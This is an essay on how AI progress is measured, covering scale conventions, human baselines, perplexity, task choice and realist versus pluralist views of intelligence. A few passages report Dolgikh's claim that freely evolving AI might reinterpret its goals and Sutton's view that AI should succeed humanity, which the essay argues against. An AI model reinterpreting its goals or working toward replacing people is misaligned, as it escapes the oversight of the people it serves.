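| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

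"Twice as capable" has no meaning on Epoch's scale because, as with Elo ratings, only the gaps between scores matter. Astra's score is a third higher than GPT-4's, but if Epoch subtracted 100 from every ability and difficulty, Astra's score would be 2.6 times GPT-4's (67 against 25.8) and every prediction would stay the same. Epoch could also multiply every ability and difficulty by ten and divide every slope by ten without changing the predictions. The zero and the unit are conventions, which Epoch set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Any other two models and numbers would have worked as well.

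The ratio between two gaps stays the same when a scale's zero or unit changes. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra was 17 points and the rise from o1 to GPT-5 was 7.7, so the first was 2.2 times as large, and it would be with any zero and unit Epoch might have chosen. For the same reason, it can make sense to say that progress has become twice as fast. METR spent several weeks at Anthropic examining its internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and might overstate the real improvement.

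Even comparisons between gaps depend on one more convention, the choice of the logistic formula. We could replace every score s on Epoch's index with 2^(s/10) and rewrite the formula to match. The new formula would predict the same passes and failures, but GPT-4 would score about 6,100 and Astra about 106,000. Progress that looks like a fairly straight line on Epoch's scale would look exponential on the new one, and the test results would fit both scales equally well. Only the order of the systems stays the same under every relabelling of this kind.

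The scale has no human baseline, and estimating it requires no data about people. A person who took the tests would have their ability estimated in the same way as a model's, and removing that person would only slightly change the other estimates. But people chose the benchmarks, and that choice can determine which system comes first. Suppose system A passes 80 per cent of coding tasks and 40 per cent of legal tasks, while system B passes 60 per cent of each. If all slopes are equal and both systems take every task, the system that passes more tasks gets the higher ability estimate, so A comes first only if there are more coding tasks than legal tasks.

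| Tasks in the test | A's passes | B's passes | Higher ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 coding, 5 legal | 14 | 12 | A |
| 10 coding, 10 legal | 12 | 12 | Tie |
| 5 coding, 15 legal | 10 | 12 | B |

Letting the slopes differ doesn't remove the problem and may make it worse. If most tasks involve coding, the single ability that fits the data best will be close to coding ability. Legal tasks will then seem poor at separating strong systems from weak ones, so they will get low slopes and affect the result even less.

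### Rating what a task demands

A latent scale can show that a task is hard without showing why. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) rated tasks on 18 scales, each for a different demand, such as reasoning or knowledge of a particular field. A logic puzzle might rate 4 for reasoning and 1 for knowledge, while a question about an obscure treaty might rate the reverse. Two systems that fail equally often but for different reasons would have different profiles across the scales.

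They used a language model to rate about 16,000 items from 20 benchmarks on the scales, and tested 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Using an item's ratings, they could predict with about 88 per cent accuracy whether models such as GPT-4o would answer it correctly. That figure should be compared with the model's success rate, because if a model answers 80 per cent of items correctly, always predicting success is 80 per cent accurate. Better evidence for the scales is that they also helped to predict results on benchmarks that were not used to train the predictor.

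Demand ratings have an advantage over latent difficulty, which comes from the results of whichever systems took the test. A demand rating doesn't depend on those results, so it stays the same if every system improves and can describe an item that no system has attempted.

However, the ratings follow rubrics, which are descriptions of each level written by people. Using a language model to apply them makes the process faster and more consistent, but it still depends on people because both the rubrics and most of the model's training came from them. People also decided to use 18 scales and chose what they cover. A researcher who wanted to compare bats might have included a scale for locating objects by their echoes. If a rubric defines a level of knowledge by the schooling needed to acquire it, it reintroduces a human baseline that isn't in the data.

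### Prediction loss and efficiency

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is 2 raised to the power of the model's loss, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each token. A loss of two bits gives a perplexity of 2², or 4, which means the model was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

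Unlike a latent scale, loss has a natural zero (perfect prediction) and a unit that doesn't depend on which models are tested. A model with half the loss of another needs half as many bits to encode the same text. Calculating loss requires neither data on human performance nor an examiner to judge the answers.

thezvi mentions the objection that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each need three bits to predict a certain word, but one treats it as a single token and the other as two. The first has a perplexity of 8 on that word and the second about 2.8, although they predicted it equally well. Researchers can fix this by counting bits per character instead of per token. The choice of test text is a harder problem, because a model trained mainly on computer code will do better on code than on poetry. Someone still has to make that choice, and people wrote most of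 the text available.

The other objection to loss as a measure is that it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. On OpenAI's published figures, thezvi finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Over much of that period the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 125.8 to 150, and thezvi attributes OpenAI's progress almost entirely to later training and to models that reason before they answer. Loss has since improved again, by a large margin between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Loss is therefore a good measure of one ingredient of progress but an unreliable measure of the result. Braun, for example, found that a chess network with lower loss played worse.

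One way to measure efficiency is to fix a level of performance and track how much computing power is needed to reach it. One such level is the accuracy that AlexNet, an image-labelling network, reached in 2012. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to train a network to that accuracy has since fallen by a factor of three a year. For modern AI models, estimates across several benchmarks put the fall at about a factor of six a year. Over four years, these rates would reduce the computing power needed by factors of 81 and about 1,300.

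When efficiency is measured by the number of operations a computer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, "twice as efficient" has a clear meaning because that number has a true zero. A machine can set the fixed level, as AlexNet did. But the measured rate of improvement still depends on the test, and people labelled the photographs used for AlexNet. The measure also can't be applied to an ability that no earlier system had, because there is no earlier count to compare with.

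Prices are a less direct measure. Genewein and colleagues cite two estimates of how fast the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen since 2023, one of a factor of 5 to 10 a year and the other of 13, but some of that drop comes from competition between companies. They also combine improvements in algorithms, cheaper hardware and growing investment into a single growth rate for "effective compute" of about a factor of ten a year. This rate measures growth in the inputs to AI. In Dellsén's terms, inputs promote progress without constituting it, and a company could waste them.

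### A baseline that moves

Many definitions of artificial general intelligence still compare AI with people. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and similar ones from Google and Microsoft. It points out that these definitions don't specify whether the comparison is with the best person at each task, a randomly selected person or an average of everyone. Whether a model meets one of these definitions could therefore depend on which comparison is used.

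Even if we settle on one group of people, their performance changes as they get better tools. Genewein and colleagues call the human threshold a "moving target", so they define superintelligence by comparison with experts who have only the technology of 2010. The time horizon has the same problem. If a new tool let METR's professionals do every task in half the time, a model with a 16-hour horizon would drop to eight hours without having changed. If the tool helped more with long tasks than with short ones, it would also change the apparent rate of progress. The tool might be an earlier AI model, and then one generation of AI would lower the scores of the next by making people faster.

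Genewein and colleagues also consider defining superintelligence as the point where help from a large group of people no longer improves a system's performance. Better tools could raise this bar considerably, because people using AI might still contribute something long after it had surpassed unaided people. Genewein and colleagues prefer the definition with a fixed date.

Fixing the date is similar to fixing the value of horsepower. James Watt based the unit on the work of horses, but it is now a fixed number of watts, so nobody has to test a horse to rate an engine. People could similarly provide the original unit for AI progress without being needed for later measurements. But engineers can measure the power of a new engine directly, whereas METR has to find a human time for every new task. It would have to keep hiring people to work with old tools, or estimate how long they would have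 taken. A latent scale could avoid this, because researchers could place new tasks on it according to which AI systems pass them and use human times only to label the tasks they already have.

### The choice of tasks

Changing the tasks can matter as much as changing the people. In January 2026, METR (2026) remeasured 14 models on a larger set of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose from about 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. A later correction lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent, which would still leave GPT-5 at 2 hours 51 minutes or more. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, but this was only a change from one set of mainly software tasks to another.

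METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other fields, including self-driving and general computer use. The trends there were also roughly exponential, but the horizons were very different, and METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If so, no single time horizon could describe a model, because the figure would depend on which kinds of work people cared about.

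Researchers also tend to choose tasks that a computer can mark, but METR's November update added tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, AI models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of the models, including the two that top Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These results depend on human judges, who may be inconsistent or biased, but discarding such results would leave out most work that a computer can't check.

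The same pattern appears within a single company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take people two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. In a breakdown by type of work, they succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of tasks AI can handle in real research. He is right that the chart can't be read as a forecast for every kind of work. But success at a company also depends on which tasks its staff choose to hand over, so workplace tasks, like benchmark tasks, are not a neutral sample.

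The human baseline and the human unit can therefore both be removed. If METR deleted every human time from its records, a latent scale would still rank the models. The scale would still depend on a human choice of tasks, because even random tasks come from a generator that someone chose.

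## Is a standard free of human judgement possible, and is it wanted?

Some researchers see the human choice of tasks as a bias to remove, while others think nobody could measure anything without it. They also disagree about whether a gain in capability that means nothing to people would count as progress.

### Chollet's argument for a human frame

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argues from the no-free-lunch theorems that a measure of intelligence has to specify its scope, the set of problems that count, because a system can only do well on some problems at the expense of others. He then asks whether human intelligence might be general enough to handle any problem the universe could present, in which case the human mind could serve as a model of universal intelligence.

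In "On the Measure of Intelligence", François Chollet argues that human intelligence isn't universal, and compares it to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so fitness tests would reveal a general factor, much as IQ tests do. But even the fittest person isn't adapted to the surface of Venus. Human thinking is specialised too. Given a map with a few cities, people can find a nearly optimal shortest round trip, perhaps because the task resembles navigation. When asked for the longest round trip, they do worse than a simple rule based on always choosing the farthest city.

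Chollet concludes that we have to choose a scope, and that human-relevant tasks are currently "the only scope that we can meaningfully approach and assess". He therefore considers an anthropocentric frame necessary and wants researchers to benchmark AI against human intelligence.

This is a good argument that a measure needs a scope, but not that the scope has to be human. It relies on a claim about what researchers can assess at present, and the problem of finding the longest round trip through a set of cities is a counterexample even to that claim. Suppose four cities lie at the corners of a square with sides of 1 kilometre. A trip around the edge is 4 kilometres long, a trip that uses both diagonals is about 4.83 kilometres, and anyone can check which is longer. We could also rank programs by the length of the trips they find on maps of 1,000 cities, although people are bad at this task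 and hardly anyone needs the longest route.

Chollet could reply that such a ranking isn't meaningful because we don't care about it. He does describe the value of one scope over another as "entirely subjective", and says we wouldn't be interested in a system whose scope had no overlap with ours. This is plausible, but it makes human-relevant tasks a sensible choice rather than a necessary one.

A human scope also doesn't require a human baseline, as the scoring of protein predictions shows. Chollet has a further reason to compare machines with people, because he wants to build human-like intelligence. A human benchmark suits that purpose, but others may have different aims.

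### The case for a universal scale

Universal psychometrics, a research programme associated with Hernández-Orallo, aims to extend the measurement of mental abilities from people to animals and machines. Chollet groups it with Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an attempt to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale.

The best argument for such a scale is that scales based on human performance have an upper limit. Test makers usually set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. On that scale, about one person in eight billion would score 195 or higher, and there are only about eight billion people. If two machines outscored everyone alive, they would have the same rank among people, however much they differed. The human reference group also changes. *On the universal definition of intelligence* mentions the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ scores of between 5 and 25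 points per generation, which forces test makers to keep recalculating the average.

These problems affect human baselines but not human tasks. Two machines that outscore every person may still differ in how many of our unsolved problems they can solve, and Chollet accepts that machines could generalise better than people. Human tasks do fail when a machine is good at problems that no person has thought of. A universal scale would include those problems, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give them, and Leike and Hutter showed how much that decision can change a ranking.

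### One intelligence or many

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many disagreements in the field to two views that researchers rarely state. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that all intelligent systems have to some degree, that science can discover what it is, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists think there are many such capacities, that each makes sense only in the environment where it developed, and that no common scale exists.

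Desert ants find their way home across featureless ground by keeping track of the distance and direction they have travelled. In a forest, they would do better to use landmarks. Realists can regard both methods as approximate solutions to the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists reply that human observers invented the category of "path planning", and that different animals in different places face different problems.

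For a realist, AI as a whole can progress, because newer systems may come closer to the best possible intelligence. For a pluralist, "AI has progressed" is at most shorthand for a list of improvements at particular tasks. The two sides therefore interpret the same results differently. When larger language models did better on many tasks at once, some researchers described GPT-4 as an early form of general intelligence. Melanie Mitchell, whom Oldenburg and colleagues count as a pluralist, had already warned against treating narrow successes as first steps towards a general goal. She quoted the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

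Pluralists also suspect that some steady improvements look sudden because of the way people mark tests. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer to an arithmetic problem and gets a mark only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50 to 80 and then to 95 per cent, its chance of a mark rises from 0.1 to 11 and then to 60 per cent.

Both views have problems. Realists must assume that one form of intelligence is best, but the leading candidate, AIXI, is best only relative to a choice of weights. Pluralists risk making the word "intelligence" empty. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if every successful way of coping with an environment counts, nearly every surviving species is intelligent. They suggest that other properties would then be more useful, such as how dangerous a system is to others or how efficient it is in a given environment.

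Strict pluralism also rules out too much. We can compare two ants in the same desert by how close they get to their nest. Similarly, successive versions of a coding model do much the same work for the same users, so a pluralist can accept that the later version is better at it. This resembles Dawkins's comparisons within a lineage. Pluralists have good reason to reject only comparisons between systems that do unrelated things, such as the best Core War program and the best Go program.

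People can also combine the two views, for example by believing in a single capacity but testing each skill separately because no universal test is feasible. Chollet is hard to place because Oldenburg and colleagues cite his benchmark as an example of realism, but he rejects universal intelligence as a goal.

### Replacing or redefining intelligence

The same three researchers would rather measure something else. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose to evaluate AI by its generality, which they first define as average performance over a distribution of tasks:

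$$E(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\left[f_M(t)\right]$$

where f_M(t) is model M's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of each task. They imagine three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot for all three sports. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and ends up with a robot that fails at polo. The last looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and finds that no single quantity works for all three. The first engineer succeeds without assuming a fixed list of tasks or a hidden capacity. This shows that one can pursue generality without believing in intelligence, but not that no hidden capacity exists, because Dhar and colleagues wrote the third engineer's failure into the story.

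Since two models with the same average may succeed at very different tasks, they add a measure based on difficulty. If ψ(h) is a model's average success on tasks of difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty of its successes, then

$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h-\bar h)^2\,\psi(h)\,dh \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

They call Γ a direct measure of generality, because a high value means that the model's successes are not scattered across the range of difficulty. But a model can also get a high value by being weak. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and another solves every task up to difficulty 4. The first has a Γ of 3.46 and the second 0.43, although the second can do everything the first can and more. Γ is therefore a misleading measure of progress unless we also report the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve.

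Measuring generality also requires human judgement. Dhar and colleagues ask for a "diverse and representative" sample of tasks, but someone has to decide what the sample should represent. They also criticise intelligence tests partly because the results don't match the preferences of users who compare models' answers, which makes human preference the standard.

In the January 2026 review *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen keeps the word "intelligence" and looks for a definition that fits both people and machines. Chen judges six candidates by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: a good definition should be close to the ordinary meaning of the word, exact, fruitful for science and simple. The candidates are IQ scores, complex problem-solving, reward maximisation, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency and prediction. Adaptation seems too broad,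 because bacteria adapt. Learning efficiency would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up, because children learn better than adults. Prediction comes closest, but would make a weather-forecasting system intelligent.

Chen therefore favours the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. For example, two people might foresee a good olive harvest. One puts off using olive oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses early and makes a fortune by renting them out. They predict equally well, but the second benefits more. To test a laundry robot, Chen would ask it when to hang out the clothes and then check how wet they were at the end.

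This definition relies on human judgement to decide what counts as a "benefit". Dry clothes benefit the robot's owner, not the robot. Chen acknowledges that observers may disagree about what is beneficial. For example, an animal that licks a wound might heal it or infect it. But Chen thinks some subjectivity is part of the concept of intelligence.

The first criterion also gives human opinion a lot of influence. For Chen, one weakness of learning efficiency as a definition of intelligence is that it would rank AI far above people, contrary to the prevailing view. But a definition meant to compare people and machines fairly shouldn't be rejected because it ranks machines higher. Carnap himself allowed definitions to depart from ordinary usage when this helped science. In his example, zoologists adopted a narrower concept of fish that excludes whales and seals. A definition of intelligence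 that included bacteria might likewise be acceptable if it were useful enough.

### How human-centred tests mislead

A test designed around people can give the wrong result for an AI system, even when it tests an ability that people have. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, by Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, describes two ways this can happen. One is mistaking a problem with the test for a lack of ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of false-belief tests, which check whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken. In a typical test, Anna puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves, and someone moves it to a cupboard. When asked where Anna will look, a base model, which has only learned to continue text, might not answer in the required format. But it may still give "drawer" a higher probability than "cupboard" as the next word,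 which is evidence that it can track her belief.

If developers then train the model to follow instructions and it passes the test, they may conclude that its reasoning about beliefs has improved when it has only learned to answer in the right format.

The other error, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to assume that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. If a model has learned a general method for addition that isn't the one people use, and the method works reliably on numbers the model has never seen, then the model can add. It's fair to ask whether it memorised its answers, but we can investigate that with new sums, without comparing its method with ours.

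People may also hold machines to a standard that people themselves don't meet. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. A researcher might treat a model's grammatical mistakes as proof that it doesn't know the grammar, but excuse the same mistakes in people as slips. A fair comparison gives both the same test under matched conditions. Researchers can also make the opposite error of reading human-like abilities into whatever a model writes, so they shouldn't give models the benefit of every doubt.

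The octopus is a similar case. Much of its neural processing takes place in its arms, and researchers took a long time to credit it with intelligence. Chollet remarks that we don't perceive octopus camouflage as intelligent, although it is complex and highly adaptable, because we can't relate to it as we do to language or tool use. Yet we could measure the camouflage by how often predators overlook the animal, without comparing the octopus to a person or wanting camouflage ourselves. Chollet's example therefore suggests that we can also assess tasks that aren't relevant to humans.

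### Machines that diverge from people

In *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, Dolgikh (2024) argues that human tests will become less suitable as AI develops. Similar behaviour doesn't imply similar minds. For example, some fish reportedly pass the mirror test for self-recognition, as great apes do. Dolgikh also expects the most successful AI systems to be those that evolve freely, because outside restrictions can exclude good adaptations. Such systems could form their own intentions and reinterpret their original goals. Since machines can change much faster than biological species, their minds would become less and less like ours.

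The argument about restrictions is valid only in a limited sense. If three possible designs would score 3, 7 and 9, excluding the last lowers the best available score to 7, but excluding the first leaves it at 9. In practice, a restriction may even help a system find a good design sooner by leaving fewer to search. The argument also applies only to systems that evolve freely, whereas developers choose how to train current models and which ones to keep.

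The growing distance is harder to assess, because Dolgikh doesn't define the space for measuring it and only assumes that one could exist. If machines and people moved in the same direction at different speeds, a scale built for people could still apply, provided it extended far enough. Dolgikh's argument therefore requires machines to move in a different direction, and the main reason to expect this is the assumption that they evolve freely.

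The evidence about existing systems is also thin. In what Dolgikh describes as quick experiments without statistical significance, a GPT model failed to understand a slightly scrambled question about which of several made-up things was larger. Dolgikh took this as a sign that the model lacked real reasoning, partly because people can usually make sense of distorted speech. But Dolgikh warns against this kind of comparison with people in the rest of the argument. The conclusion that machine intelligence might diverge from ours is still plausible, but the argument doesn't show that it will.

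### Describing capability and calling it progress

A claim of progress describes what a system can do and evaluates it. These debates often conflate whether the description can be free of human values with whether the evaluation can.

A standard free of human judgement is possible for particular abilities. Whether one program finds longer round trips than another on 1,000 given maps doesn't depend on anyone's values, even though people may have chosen the maps. Combining many abilities into one score is harder because it requires weights, and nobody has found a set of weights that is both neutral and unique.

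Even if someone found a standard free of human judgement, it might not be wanted. A neutral scale could show that a new system is more capable than an old one, but, like universal intelligence, it would give credit for skill at harmful goals as well as good ones. People who call the change progress are at least partly recommending it, and companies and governments cite progress as a reason to spend money and accept risks. If they based such claims on a neutral measure, they would still be making a value judgement, but it would be harder to notice and nobody would have had to defend it. This is a good reason for people to keep using their own values to judge progress, whether or not a neutral standard is possible.

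We may want human-centred descriptions even of very unfamiliar systems. Oldenburg and colleagues ask how anyone could tell whether a machine was becoming dangerous without metrics that make sense to people. Danger depends on both the system and those it might harm, so a description that left people out would omit what we most need to know. Dolgikh adds that even a benevolent intelligence might not behave as we would like if it differed enough from ours.

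### Successor systems

Some people would count the advance of machines as progress even if humans didn't benefit. The roboticist Hans Moravec presented intelligent machines as humanity's descendants in *Mind Children* (1988), and the computer scientist Richard Sutton has more recently argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it.

Parents can be glad that their children achieve things the parents will never understand or benefit from, and we might feel the same about machines. It also seems arbitrary to limit progress to one species. Chollet observes that people have a poor record of recognising intelligence in other cultures and in animals, so perhaps we are also poor judges of what more advanced minds would achieve.

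These are good reasons not to care only about human beings, but they don't remove human values from the standard. "Human values" can mean values that favour humans or values that humans hold. Parents who are glad about their children's lives don't judge those lives by how they themselves benefit, but they still think it is good for a life to go well or for someone to understand the world. People who feel this way about machines apply values they already hold to new beings. Sen's standard, the quality of the lives that beings can lead, could also include machines if they had lives that could go well or badly, but we can't find out whether they do by measuring their capability.

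A more radical view is that greater capability is progress in itself, whether or not anyone experiences or benefits from it. If machines without any experiences replaced us and went on finding round trips through more and more cities, they would keep advancing by some neutral measures. Someone could value this without contradicting themselves, but the measurements would not be a reason for the rest of us to agree, just as higher fitness is not a reason to approve of the lives of Sen's slaves.

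Supporters of succession can object that people are judges in their own case. Sen conceded something similar when he noted that humans do the judging. The risk of bias is real, and we should respond by asking whose interests we have left out. A capability score can't correct for that bias because it doesn't measure anyone's interests. We may also remain unsure whether advanced machines have lives that can go well or badly. That uncertainty is a much stronger reason against letting machines replace people than against living alongside them, because nobody could undo a mistaken replacement.
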